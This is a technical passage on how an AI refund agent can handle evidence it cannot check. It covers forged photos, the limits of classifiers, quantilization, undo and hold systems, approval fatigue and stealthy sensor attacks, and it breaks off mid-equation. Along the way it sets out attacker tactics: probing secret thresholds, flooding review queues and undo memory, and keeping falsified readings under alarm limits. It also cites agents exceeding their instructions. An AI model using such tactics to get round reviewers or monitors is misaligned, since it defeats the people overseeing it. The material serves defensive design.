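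Forged photographs of damage are already a problem for online sellers. In *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, 肖 (2026) describes a man who used AI to make pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit. He obtained refunds on more than 100 orders worth over 16,000 yuan and resold the undamaged fruit. A court in Hunan province convicted him of fraud. A lawyer quoted in the report says sellers struggle to prove such pictures false, partly because shopping platforms compress uploaded images, which may destroy the original data.

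A law professor in the same report suggests comparing disputed claims with packing videos, original product pictures and delivery records. A packing video could show that the lamp was intact when it left the shop, but not whether it broke on the way or the customer forged the photograph.

The shop could get better evidence by asking for the lamp back. An inspector could see whether it was broken and compare its serial number with the order, in case the customer sent back a different one. WSOC TV's *Warehouse uses AI to fight fraudulent returns* (2026) reports on a warehouse in Valencia, California, that tries to detect fraud in returned goods. But return postage can cost more than a cheap item is worth, and a shop that refunds without a return has only the customer's evidence of damage.

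## Deciding whether to act on a claim that cannot be checked

A shop that pays refunds based on a photograph will sometimes be wrong, but it can choose which mistakes to risk and limit how much each one costs.

### When two worlds look the same

The theorem that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved about true and false approvals, mentioned earlier, also covers other claims that an agent can't verify. They divide what an agent observes into verified evidence and unverified information. For the lamp, the shop's records verify the order, the price and the delivery date. The customer's email and photograph are unverified. The theorem applies to any two possible worlds that meet these conditions:

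- A refund is right in one world, where the lamp arrived broken, and wrong in the other, where it arrived intact.
- In the world with the intact lamp, an attacker can produce the unverified information using only inputs the attacker controls, and no verified evidence rules it out.
- The agent observes exactly the same thing in both worlds, including its memory, the conversation so far and the result of every check.

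A decision rule, which may involve chance, gives each observation some probability *p* of a refund. Since the observation is the same in both worlds, so is *p*. The agent wrongly pays with probability *p* if the lamp was intact, and wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p* if it was broken. The two error probabilities always add up to 1:

*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of the two error probabilities must therefore be 1/2 or more. If the rule involves no chance, *p* is 0 or 1 and the agent is always wrong in one of the worlds. A more intelligent model has the same limit, because the theorem covers every possible way of using the same observation.

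The theorem does not show that such a pair of worlds exists in any particular deployment, because that depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which standard decides whether an action is right. No such pair exists for a forged approval, because the shop has its own list of approvals, but a pair does exist for the lamp if a genuine photograph could look exactly like the forgery. Verification in the theorem includes the budget for checks, so the price of the item can matter too. For example, a shop might inspect a returned $180 lamp but not a $12 mug.

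Better verification helps by distinguishing a true claim from a false one that would otherwise look the same, as a trusted inspector could by determining whether the lamp arrived broken. Even an unreliable check helps. Suppose software flags 60% of forged photographs and 5% of genuine ones, and the shop refuses the flagged claims. It wrongly pays 40% of forged claims and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones, so the error rates add up to 45% instead of 100%. The theorem still applies to any forgery the software misses if a genuine photograph could look identical, and attackers who can test their pictures against the software will submit the ones that pass.

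If every set of checks available to the designer leaves at least one such pair, no choice of checks removes the tradeoff. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect this to become more common as agents become more autonomous, because attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts while each check covers only some of them. They argue this informally, without proving it. Their claim is plausible for a general-purpose assistant, but the refund agent makes so few kinds of decision that the shop can list the claims it can't verify and decide in advance how to treat each one.

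### What each mistake costs

To choose *p*, the shop also needs to know how often each world occurs and how much each error costs. Suppose a wrong refund costs $200, and a wrong refusal costs $50 in complaints and lost business. Let *t* be the probability that a claim is true, given everything the agent has observed. Paying then costs 200(1 − *t*) on average and refusing costs 50*t*, so the shop should pay when

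200(1 − *t*) < 50*t*, which means *t* > 0.8.

At *t* = 0.9, paying costs $20 on average and refusing costs $45. At *t* = 0.7, paying costs $60 and refusing costs $35.

In the earlier example, 2% of the shop's 1,000 monthly claims were forged. If the forgeries look just like honest claims, *t* is 0.98 for every claim. Paying them all would cost $4,000 a month in wrong refunds, while refusing them all would cost $49,000 in wrong refusals. If the forged share rises to 20%, *t* falls to 0.8 and either policy would cost $40,000 a month.

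A shop that has no reliable estimate of *t* could choose *p* to limit its worst-case average cost. If it refunds a random fifth of the claims it can't verify, a false claim costs 0.2 × $200 = $40 on average and a true one costs 0.8 × $50 = $40. The average is then $40 per claim whatever share of the claims attackers forge, and no other value of *p* guarantees a lower maximum. But with 2% of claims forged, this policy costs $40,000 a month, compared with $4,000 for refunding every claim, and four in five honest customers get nothing. The software would also have to make the random choice only once per order, or refused customers could resubmit their claims until they got a refund.

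### How attackers respond to a threshold

The shop has to estimate *t* from past claims, and attackers can make future claims differ from past ones. Suppose last month 500 claims came with a photograph showing both the damage and the shipping label, and 490 of them were honest. A model trained on these claims scores such claims at 0.98, so the shop pays them. Attackers learn this and submit 150 such forged claims alongside the usual 490 honest ones. Only 77% of these claims are true, which is below the threshold, but the model still scores each one at 0.98. The shop may be slow to correct the score because it often never finds out that a claim it paid was false.

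*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo et al., 2015) describes this situation as a game. One player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other knows the rule and can change whatever it measures, with some effort or expense. In the paper's example, a school uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success, so parents buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. A rejected person will change the evidence whenever acceptance is worth more than the effort and expense of changing it. Similarly, an attacker who is sure of a $200 refund will forge a photograph if the effort, expense and risk of punishment come to less than $200.

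The player who publishes the rule should choose it with this response in mind. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule when the costs of faking have a fairly simple structure, and prove that the general problem is computationally intractable. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method classified reviews more accurately than a standard method, even when spammers gamed the rule only a little and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

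Attackers can discover a secret threshold by testing, just as they can discover the refund limit. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people also try to manipulate rules they don't know. Varying the threshold at random may help a little. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) cites research in which a random detection threshold could force attackers to use less efficient attacks.

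#### The cost of faking

How much a shop can learn from evidence depends on how hard the evidence is to fake. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best test when the person being tested can secretly falsify its inputs, as carmakers did when they fitted devices that lowered emissions only during testing. The best test demands more than the tester needs. For example, a shop that wants to pay for any damage might demand evidence of severe damage.

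If faking is hard enough, the shop can set this standard at a level that no dishonest customer would find worth faking. Honest customers with minor damage may exaggerate it to reach the standard, which is easier for them because they have less to fake. The shop then pays every honest claim and no dishonest one. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this exaggeration "productive falsification" and prove that the best test has to allow it.

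When faking is cheaper, the shop must also pay some claims that fall short of the standard. Suppose convincing evidence of severe damage costs $60 to forge and guarantees a $200 refund. A dishonest customer who forges it gains $140, so they will forge it unless a weaker claim has at least a 70% chance of the same refund. Paying 70% of dishonest weak claims is costly, but if the shop paid fewer, those customers would all forge the evidence and get refunds. If faking is cheaper still, the shop must also turn down some honest claims that meet the standard.

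If faking costs nothing, the test gives the shop no useful information unless it can detect fakes. Image generators have brought the cost of a forged photograph close to zero. Even a moderate cost may deter attackers less than the model suggests, because they can reuse their methods. A technique that costs $60 to develop costs only $1.20 per claim over 50 orders.

Testing for longer doesn't remove the difficulty. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who keeps a worker on probation and chooses a new test at each moment. A bad worker can see the test and pay to fake the result. To deter faking, the employer has to limit how much each test could reveal. An employer who cannot commit to future decisions ends up either deciding correctly after a costly delay or deciding immediately and risking a mistake. A shop that checks a suspicious customer over several orders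 may face a similar trade-off.

### Actions that cost less when they are wrong

If the shop has options that cost little whether or not the claim is true, it can do better than paying in full or refusing. The table gives illustrative costs for the lamp.

| Action | Cost if the claim is false | Cost if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Full refund | $200 | $0 |
| Refusal | $0 | $50 |
| $40 refund, and the customer keeps the lamp | $40 | $30 |
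| Replacement once the customer returns the lamp | $20 | $25 |

A full refund on a true claim counts as no cost because the shop owes the money. A customer who gets only $40 for a broken lamp will be less unhappy than one who gets nothing. The replacement costs $20 in postage and inspection, plus $5 for the inconvenience to an honest customer.

At these prices, a replacement is the cheapest choice when *t* is between about 0.44 and 0.88. The shop should refuse below that range and pay in full above it. If a return is impractical, the $40 refund is cheapest when *t* is between about 0.67 and 0.84.

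The replacement also costs the shop at most $25 per claim, so the shop can choose it without estimating *t*. It gives attackers little reason to lie, because someone who sends back an intact lamp only gets another one. The partial refund, by contrast, pays $40 to anyone willing to send a false email, or $2,000 to an attacker with 50 orders.

The $25 bound assumes that the lamp in a false claim is intact. An inspector can see that a returned lamp is broken but may not be able to tell when it broke. A customer who dropped the lamp at home would then get a free replacement. If each lamp costs the shop $90, the worst case rises to $110, still well below $200.

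The agent can also escalate a claim to someone who can find out more. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list consulting the user, checking external records and verifying the sender's identity cryptographically as ways to resolve an ambiguity. Escalation helps if a staff member can call the carrier, question the customer or ask for the lamp back. Having a human decide is not enough, because the theorem applies equally to a staff member who sees only the same email and photograph.

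### Sampling from trusted actions

The shop can write out a table of costs because its agent has only a few options. An agent with many possible actions might instead estimate how good each one is and pick the best. This is dangerous if false information can make a harmful action look excellent.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches AI safety, proposed an alternative called *quantilization*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea. The agent starts from a *base distribution* of actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by estimated usefulness and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%, and with *q* = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it gets closer to always picking the action in the base distribution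 with the highest estimated usefulness.

#### The 1/*q* bound

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer keeps only a fraction *q* of the base's total probability, then scales up what is left by 1/*q* so that it adds up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was:

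*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this step in full, including the case where the cutoff falls in the middle of an action's probability. Now let *C*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* causes, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *C*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*C*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*C*(*a*)

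The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is the base distribution's expected cost divided by *q*. The formula doesn't include the estimates of usefulness, so the bound holds even if an attacker has corrupted all of them. The attacker can decide which actions rank highest, but cannot make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the base distribution.

Suppose that on each ticket (a customer's request for help), trusted staff have a 1 in 400 chance of making a $200 mistake, and their other actions do no harm. The base cost is then $0.50 a ticket on average. If an attacker makes the mistake look like the best option, an agent that always picks the option that looks best will lose $200. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will make the mistake at most 1 time in 40, so its expected cost is at most $5 a ticket.

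Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best strategy of its kind. Concentrating on a single action is risky because an action that does little harm overall when staff take it rarely can do a lot when an agent always takes it. If an action does $500 of harm each time and staff take it on 1 ticket in 1,000, it adds only $0.50 a ticket to the base cost, but an agent that always takes it does $500 of harm on every ticket. Carey points out that methods that score actions on both usefulness and resemblance to human behaviour carry the same risk if they pick only the highest-scoring action.

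#### Limits of the guarantee

The $5 bound applies to the expected loss, so a single ticket can still cost $200. If each of 100 tickets has an independent 1 in 40 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 92%. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The system would still need a ceiling on total refunds.

The base cost must also be calculated without subtracting hidden benefits. Suppose staff mistakes cost $5 a ticket, but staff also do $4.50 worth of good that the estimates of usefulness miss. The net cost is $0.50, but a quantilizer might reproduce the mistakes without the benefits, so the true limit is $50. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, the base's net cost gives no guarantee for any quantilizer with *q* below 1. Only straightforward imitation of the base then has a guarantee.

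Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot got a higher score for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel far without falling. Quantilizers outperformed agents trained to maximise the score on all three tasks. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two tasks, and on the hopping task only the strictest quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, was substantially better than imitation. The tests included no attacker, so they don't show how well quantilizers work against deliberate deception.

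#### When the same evidence would fool the base

The bound is a multiple of the base cost, so it is useful only while that cost is low. The $0.50 figure came from ordinary tickets, but staff who saw the forged photograph of the lamp might pay the refund 90% of the time, at an average cost of $180. With *q* = 0.1, the bound would then be $1,800, which is useless because the shop can lose at most $200. The bound reaches $200 once the evidence would fool staff 10% of the time.

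A comment on the blog post *when to use quantilization* raises a similar problem with choosing a teacher at random from those whose students score well in tests. The method works if teaching to the test accounts for only a limited part of the scores in the whole group. If every teacher exploits the test as far as possible, that limit disappears.

Quantilization therefore protects best against actions that trusted people would rarely take even after seeing the same false evidence. Staff who believed the lamp was broken would still be very unlikely to send the customer a list of other customers' addresses, so a quantilizer would also be unlikely to send it.

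The shop could extend the protection to refunds by taking the base distribution from what staff would do if they saw only the verified records. The photograph could then affect the ranking but not the base distribution. If staff without photographs would refund 1 claim in 400 immediately and ask for the item back in nearly all other cases, even the most convincing forgery could raise the chance of an immediate refund to at most 1 in 40. The same limit would apply to genuine photographs, so almost every honest customer would have to return the lamp.

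## Delaying, confirming and undoing actions

When the refund agent wrongly decides to pay, the shop may still be able to stop the payment or get the money back. How much this limits the harm depends on whether the action can be reversed and whether anyone discovers the mistake in time.

### Which actions can be undone

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. The examples below apply their definitions to the refund agent. The last column shows how they labelled 536 existing tools that agents can call.

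| Class | Example | Suggested policy | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up an order | Act freely | 62.1% |
| Restorable | Editing a private note after saving the old version | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
| Compensable | Booking a courier who charges a small cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | Paying a refund that only the customer or a bank can return | Ask every time | 7.3% |
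| Irreversible | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Never act without approval | 21.5% |

Draft labels put 115 of the 203 tools that change anything in the irreversible class. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe, so the tools may be harder to reverse than the table suggests.

Restoring an earlier state exactly requires a full record of that state and permission to write it back. It also requires that nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it, so a disclosed secret cannot be recalled. If a shop emails a customer's home address to a stranger, deleting the email from the shop's outbox does not remove the stranger's copy. Unlike a leaked password, which a company can replace, a home address is hard to change.

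*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the harmful cases where the outcome was known, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to report disasters than small mistakes, so permanent loss is probably less common in ordinary use.

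Undoing an action can also destroy later work. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then made a legitimate edit, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the legitimate edit in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept it in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits changed the same line, and the method left the conflict for a person to resolve. Similarly, if the shop reversed one false entry by restoring yesterday's copy of its order database, it would lose today's orders.

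### Undo systems for agents

An early proposal, *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is based on the idea that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that will produce it. The agent acts first, and the user then keeps or reverses the result.

To undo a request to an online service, GoEX looks up the reverse request in a table. For example, if the agent has just posted a message, the reverse request deletes it. If the table has no entry, a language model writes the reverse request, and GoEX records whether it worked. For a database, GoEX can leave a change provisional until the user accepts it. It uses the version-control program Git to undo changes to files.

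Some actions cannot be undone, so GoEX also includes *damage confinement*, which limits what the agent can reach. If a user asks the agent to send a Slack message, the agent gets credentials for Slack but not for the user's bank. This would not protect the shop's money, since the refund agent needs access to payments to do its normal work. Patil and colleagues described a design and did not measure what share of actions it could reverse.

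Later systems borrowed more from databases, where a *transaction* is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of these systems. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions taken so that an undo agent can reverse them, starting with the latest. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory included any way to roll back changes, and even fewer could reverse effects on the outside world.

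Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tested copying the agent's workspace before each risky command and restoring the copy if the command fails. This restored the workspace after all 20 failures that Yan induced. The time to install a software package rose from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of 39%, although the paper reports an overhead of 14.5%. This approach offers little protection against deception, because a deceived agent's commands usually succeed and the system then discards the saved copy.

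Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, keeps all of an agent's changes provisional until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed, so the agent can notice and reverse unexpected effects. Agents reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks that had hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less.

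### Holding actions back until the end of a task

A system can avoid having to undo an email by delaying when it is sent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes file changes in a separate copy and puts messages and other external actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks all of them together, including which data each one came from, and then either releases or discards them.

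Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in a test before they could do harm, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed the workflows around the gaps in those defences, so the comparison favours Cordon. In a separate test of five failed tasks, the agent passed all 15 checks of whether it could resume work after a rollback. Once Cordon releases an external action, it can only record what happened and help people repair the damage.

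*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compares holding emails back with trying to repair the damage after sending them. The test included 500 emails that should not have been sent because the task failed or the system cancelled it.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Run compensating actions after a failure | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
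| Atomix, which holds emails until the task is complete | 0 |
| Atomix, with emails placed in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. As the last row shows, a designer who wrongly marks an irreversible action as reversible loses most of the protection.

In the Atomix test, an event such as a timeout or a failed tool triggered each cancellation. A forged photograph would not trigger one, because every step of the false refund works as intended. Designers using Atomix must add their own check on whether the action is right. Holding an action back therefore limits the effects of deception only if a person or system can detect the deception before the action is released.

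Attempts to recover from a fault can cause harm too. Suppose the payment software pays a refund but its confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent may assume the payment failed and pay again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations with two small open models. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when there was no fault, but recovered from faults in only 46.7% of the cases where they had shown they could do the task. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials.

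The shop can prevent double payments by attaching a unique code to each refund, which lets the payment service recognise and ignore repeated requests. In UndoBench, the three tasks whose services supported such codes had no duplicates. Without such support, the agent may never learn what happened. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that an unknown outcome at an outside service stays unknown until that service provides a way to resolve it.

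### A 48-hour hold on refunds

Suppose the shop's payment software holds each refund for 48 hours while staff audit it, and the audit catches 90% of false refunds. In the original example, the agent paid 10 forged claims a month at an average of $120 each, a monthly loss of $1,200. With the audit, the expected monthly loss falls to $120.

The worst case is still a loss of $5,000 a day, the refund ceiling, because the 90% figure comes from past forgeries and an attacker may find a kind that the auditors always miss. The shop would then lose the full amount each day, but the losses would start two days later.

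The hold is more useful if staff discover the attack another way, such as when a customer reports a stolen account. At the ceiling, up to $10,000 of refunds would be on hold at any time, and the shop could cancel all of them.

To reach 90%, auditors need evidence that the agent did not have. Within two days, they may be able to question the carrier, or the same photograph may appear in another claim.

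The audit also has to save more than it costs. Staff would check 990 refunds a month to save $1,080, so each check would have to cost less than about $1.09. In the earlier example of an attack, where 20% of claims are forged and the agent pays 90% of those, checking 980 refunds would save $19,440, so each check could cost up to about $19.80. A shop might therefore audit a small sample in normal times and every refund once the sample shows a rise in fraud.

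Delay would also make 980 honest customers wait two extra days in a normal month so that staff could stop nine false refunds. The shop could hold only large refunds or those to new accounts, but attackers would then aim for refunds that avoid the hold. Delay also defeats the purpose of some actions. If the shop holds an order cancellation for 48 hours, the parcel may leave before the cancellation takes effect.

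### How many approvals an agent needs

Many agents ask a person to confirm important actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* proposes two measures of how much work this creates. Let *v*ᵢ be the number of approvals that task *i* requires. The *human-in-the-loop load* is the sum of *v*ᵢ over all the tasks the agent completes. The second measure, TCR@*k*, is the share of all *n* tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each:

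TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks that the agent completes without approval. The researchers measured both metrics on AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini and without attacks. The first agent in the table asks for approval before every consequential action. The others track untrusted data with integrity labels, as FIDES does, and ask only when an action would break a policy.

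| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The researchers built their own agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. Its planner uses the policies to avoid steps that would need approval, where possible. With a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

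Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data once, instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But one mistaken endorsement can let through ten harmful actions.

Sorting actions by reversibility does less to reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi's system, which sorts actions this way, would have asked for approval 1,904 times across 1,209 recorded tasks without attacks. A simple rule that asks before any action that writes data would have asked 1,895 times. In attacked runs, their system covered all 29 harmful actions they could identify, while the simple rule covered 18. But the difference came entirely from their system treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data.

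### How carefully people approve

Both measures assume that the person makes the right decision. Data from Claude Code suggest that people often approve without much thought. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of those commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. The same users seem to examine plans more closely, since they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them.

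In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files.

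Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval, but the gap is very large. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not web pages, files or the agent's explanations, so injected text cannot influence it directly. An early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A classifier like this would be unlikely to block the $180 refund for the intact lamp, because paying refunds is the agent's job.

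The person who confirms an action can also be misled by the same false evidence that misled the agent.

### Designing the approval step

The approval screen should show the exact action, including the amount, the recipient and whether anyone can reverse it. Ordinary software should produce this description from the pending request, because the agent's own summary may repeat what an attacker told it. For a refund, the screen should separate facts confirmed in the shop's records from the customer's unconfirmed claims. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* similarly recommends showing where data came from and whether it is trusted.

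An action may look harmless until the approver sees what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a screen that links earlier steps to their combined effect instead of listing them chronologically. The refund agent's screen could show that a $40 refund would be the customer's sixth that week.

The shop can approve actions in batches if they are similar, cheap and easy to reverse. For example, a manager might approve 20 late-parcel vouchers at once if the shop can cancel unused vouchers. Refunds that depend on photographs need separate decisions because the evidence differs each time. Disclosures of private data also need separate decisions, and Prudentia omits blanket permission for them because the right decision depends so much on the situation.

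The payment software should accept a refund release only from a named staff member who can check evidence beyond the claim, and it could require a second person for large amounts. Neither the agent nor a second model that has read the same email should be able to release refunds. Each approval should also be narrow, as in Cordon, where an approval covers one action and one destination for a limited time, so nobody can reuse it for a different payment.

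The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews an action before the hold ends. Automatic release is convenient for honest customers but pays every false claim that staff did not review, while automatic cancellation is safer for the shop but worse for customers. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) suggests automatically cancelling changes that are not confirmed in time, but leaves open how to do this without stopping legitimate work that takes a long time. The shop could release small refunds automatically and hold large ones until someone has checked them.

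### Flooding the review queue

An attacker can weaken a review by overloading the reviewers. Suppose staff can check 40 refunds a day, and the shop normally pays about 33. An attacker adds 87 false claims a day on $10 items, which brings the total to about 120. The refunds now come to about $4,830 a day, which is still under the $5,000 ceiling, but staff can check only a third of them. If they choose at random and the rest go out automatically, the audit catches 30% of false refunds instead of 90%. The lower rate also applies to any expensive false claims the attacker has mixed in.

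Checking the largest refunds first would solve this problem. Staff would still see nearly all the normal claims, and the 80 refunds they skipped would cost about $800. The attacker could respond with larger claims, but these would soon reach the daily ceiling. If the software instead kept every unchecked refund on hold, the attacker would gain no money but could make honest customers wait for weeks. An attacker can open many new accounts, so new accounts should have a separate queue with its own limit.

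Flooding may also make each check less careful. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened with ordinary prompts, when nobody was trying to tire the testers. Limiting repeated attempts can reduce this pressure. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person to take over. If nobody is available, it ends the session.

Undo systems can be flooded as well. *enclawed* (2026) describes one that stores recent actions in limited memory and treats an action as permanent once newer ones push it out. An attacker who gets the agent to perform many trivial actions could therefore make a harmful one permanent before anyone notices. A designer can prevent this by reserving space for the actions with the most serious consequences, or by making the agent stop when the memory is full.

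## Bounding machines that act on falsified sensor readings

Engineers have equations that predict the sensor readings of many machines, but a shop has none that predicts what its next customer will write. For example, a controller can predict a water tank's next thermometer reading from the water's temperature an hour ago and the heat it has added since. A large gap between prediction and reading suggests a fault or an attack, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed must keep the gap small. Engineers can use that limit to calculate how far such an attacker could push the machine.

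The methods described earlier for recovering a machine's true state work only when fewer than half of its sensors give false readings. The bounds in this section can hold even when the attacker controls every sensor, because they rely on the equations and an alarm.

### What an alarm lets through

Suppose a heater keeps a tank at 60°C in a room at 20°C. Let *x*(*k*) be how many degrees the water is above room temperature at hour *k*. Each hour the tank keeps 80% of that difference, the heater adds *u* degrees, and draughts change the temperature by *v*, which is at most 0.2 degrees either way:

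*x*(*k* + 1) = 0.8*x*(*k*) + *u*(*k*) + *v*(*k*)

An *estimator* is software that tracks the machine's state by combining such an equation with sensor readings. It predicts the next reading, and the *residual* *r* is the measured reading minus the predicted one. The estimator then corrects its estimate *x̂* by a fraction of the residual, here 0.4:

*x̂*(*k* + 1) = 0.8*x̂*(*k*) + *u*(*k*) + 0.4*r*(*k*)

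If the thermometer is accurate to within 0.25 degrees, the estimate stays within 0.5 degrees of the true temperature and the residual stays between -0.75 and 0.75. The engineers therefore set the alarm to sound when the residual falls outside that range.

A *stealthy attack* falsifies the readings without ever triggering the alarm. The attacker can send any reading that keeps the residual between −0.75 and 0.75. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what this does to the estimation error *e* = *x* − *x̂*:

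*e*(*k* + 1) = 0.8*e*(*k*) + *d*(*k*), where *d*(*k*) = *v*(*k*) − 0.4*r*(*k*)

The size of *d* is at most 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5. If the error starts at zero, it can reach 0.5 after one hour, 0.9 after two and 1.22 after three. Each hour's push fades by a fifth every hour afterwards, so the total can never exceed

0.5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5

If the controller holds the estimate at 60°C, the water will be between 57.5°C and 62.5°C under any stealthy attack, however long it lasts. This worst-case bound assumes that the equation is right.

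Accurate readings would correct the estimate, shrinking its error by 60% each hour. A stealthy attacker can cancel that correction, and the error then shrinks only as fast as the tank loses heat. Some machines do not settle on their own. A tank with no drain keeps any extra water it receives, which gives a factor of 1, and a balancing robot that tips slightly will tip further, which gives a factor above 1. With the same limit of 0.5 on *d*, the largest possible error is as follows:

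| Factor | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | None |
| 1.1 | 8 | 582 | None |

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) finds the same danger in machines with many interacting quantities. If the machine is unstable without control and the attacker falsifies every sensor, the error can grow without limit without triggering the alarm. Protecting some of the sensors can restore a limit if their true readings are enough to contain the error.

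Hashemi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system's equations, estimator and alarm rule, and can read and alter every sensor at every step. Few real attackers could do all this. They compare the assumption to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake, because a design that survives this attacker will also survive weaker ones.

### When the alarm also sounds by mistake

Engineers often model sensor noise with a bell curve, which allows rare, very large errors, so any alarm threshold will produce some false alarms. A stealthy attack stops these false alarms, and an alert operator might notice their absence.

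*On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) studies *hidden attacks*, which keep the alarm rate at its normal level. If the alarm usually sounds on 1% of readings, the attacker can push the residual over the alarm threshold on 1% of them. The alarm doesn't record how far the residual exceeds the threshold, so the attacker can exceed it by any amount, and the resulting estimation error has no finite worst-case bound. The paper instead bounds the error an attacker can cause when the noise and the falsified residuals stay within limits that hold with a chosen probability.

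The engineers could limit the attacker's contribution again by adding a second, much higher threshold that shuts the machine down immediately. Ordinary sensor noise would cross it very rarely, and an attacker trying to avoid detection would have to stay below it.

### Reachable sets and security metrics

A machine's *reachable set* is the set of all states an attacker can drive it into under stated limits. For the tank, it is a range of temperatures. For a machine with several interacting quantities, the set's exact shape is usually too hard to compute, so *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems* (Murguia, Shames and colleagues, 2018) encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that is much easier to calculate with.

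An ellipsoid consists of all states *x* for which *x*ᵀ*Px* is at most some constant, where the matrix *P* sets its shape. The method looks for a *P* that makes the quantity *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px* obey

*V*(*k* + 1) ≤ *aV*(*k*) + (3 − *a*)

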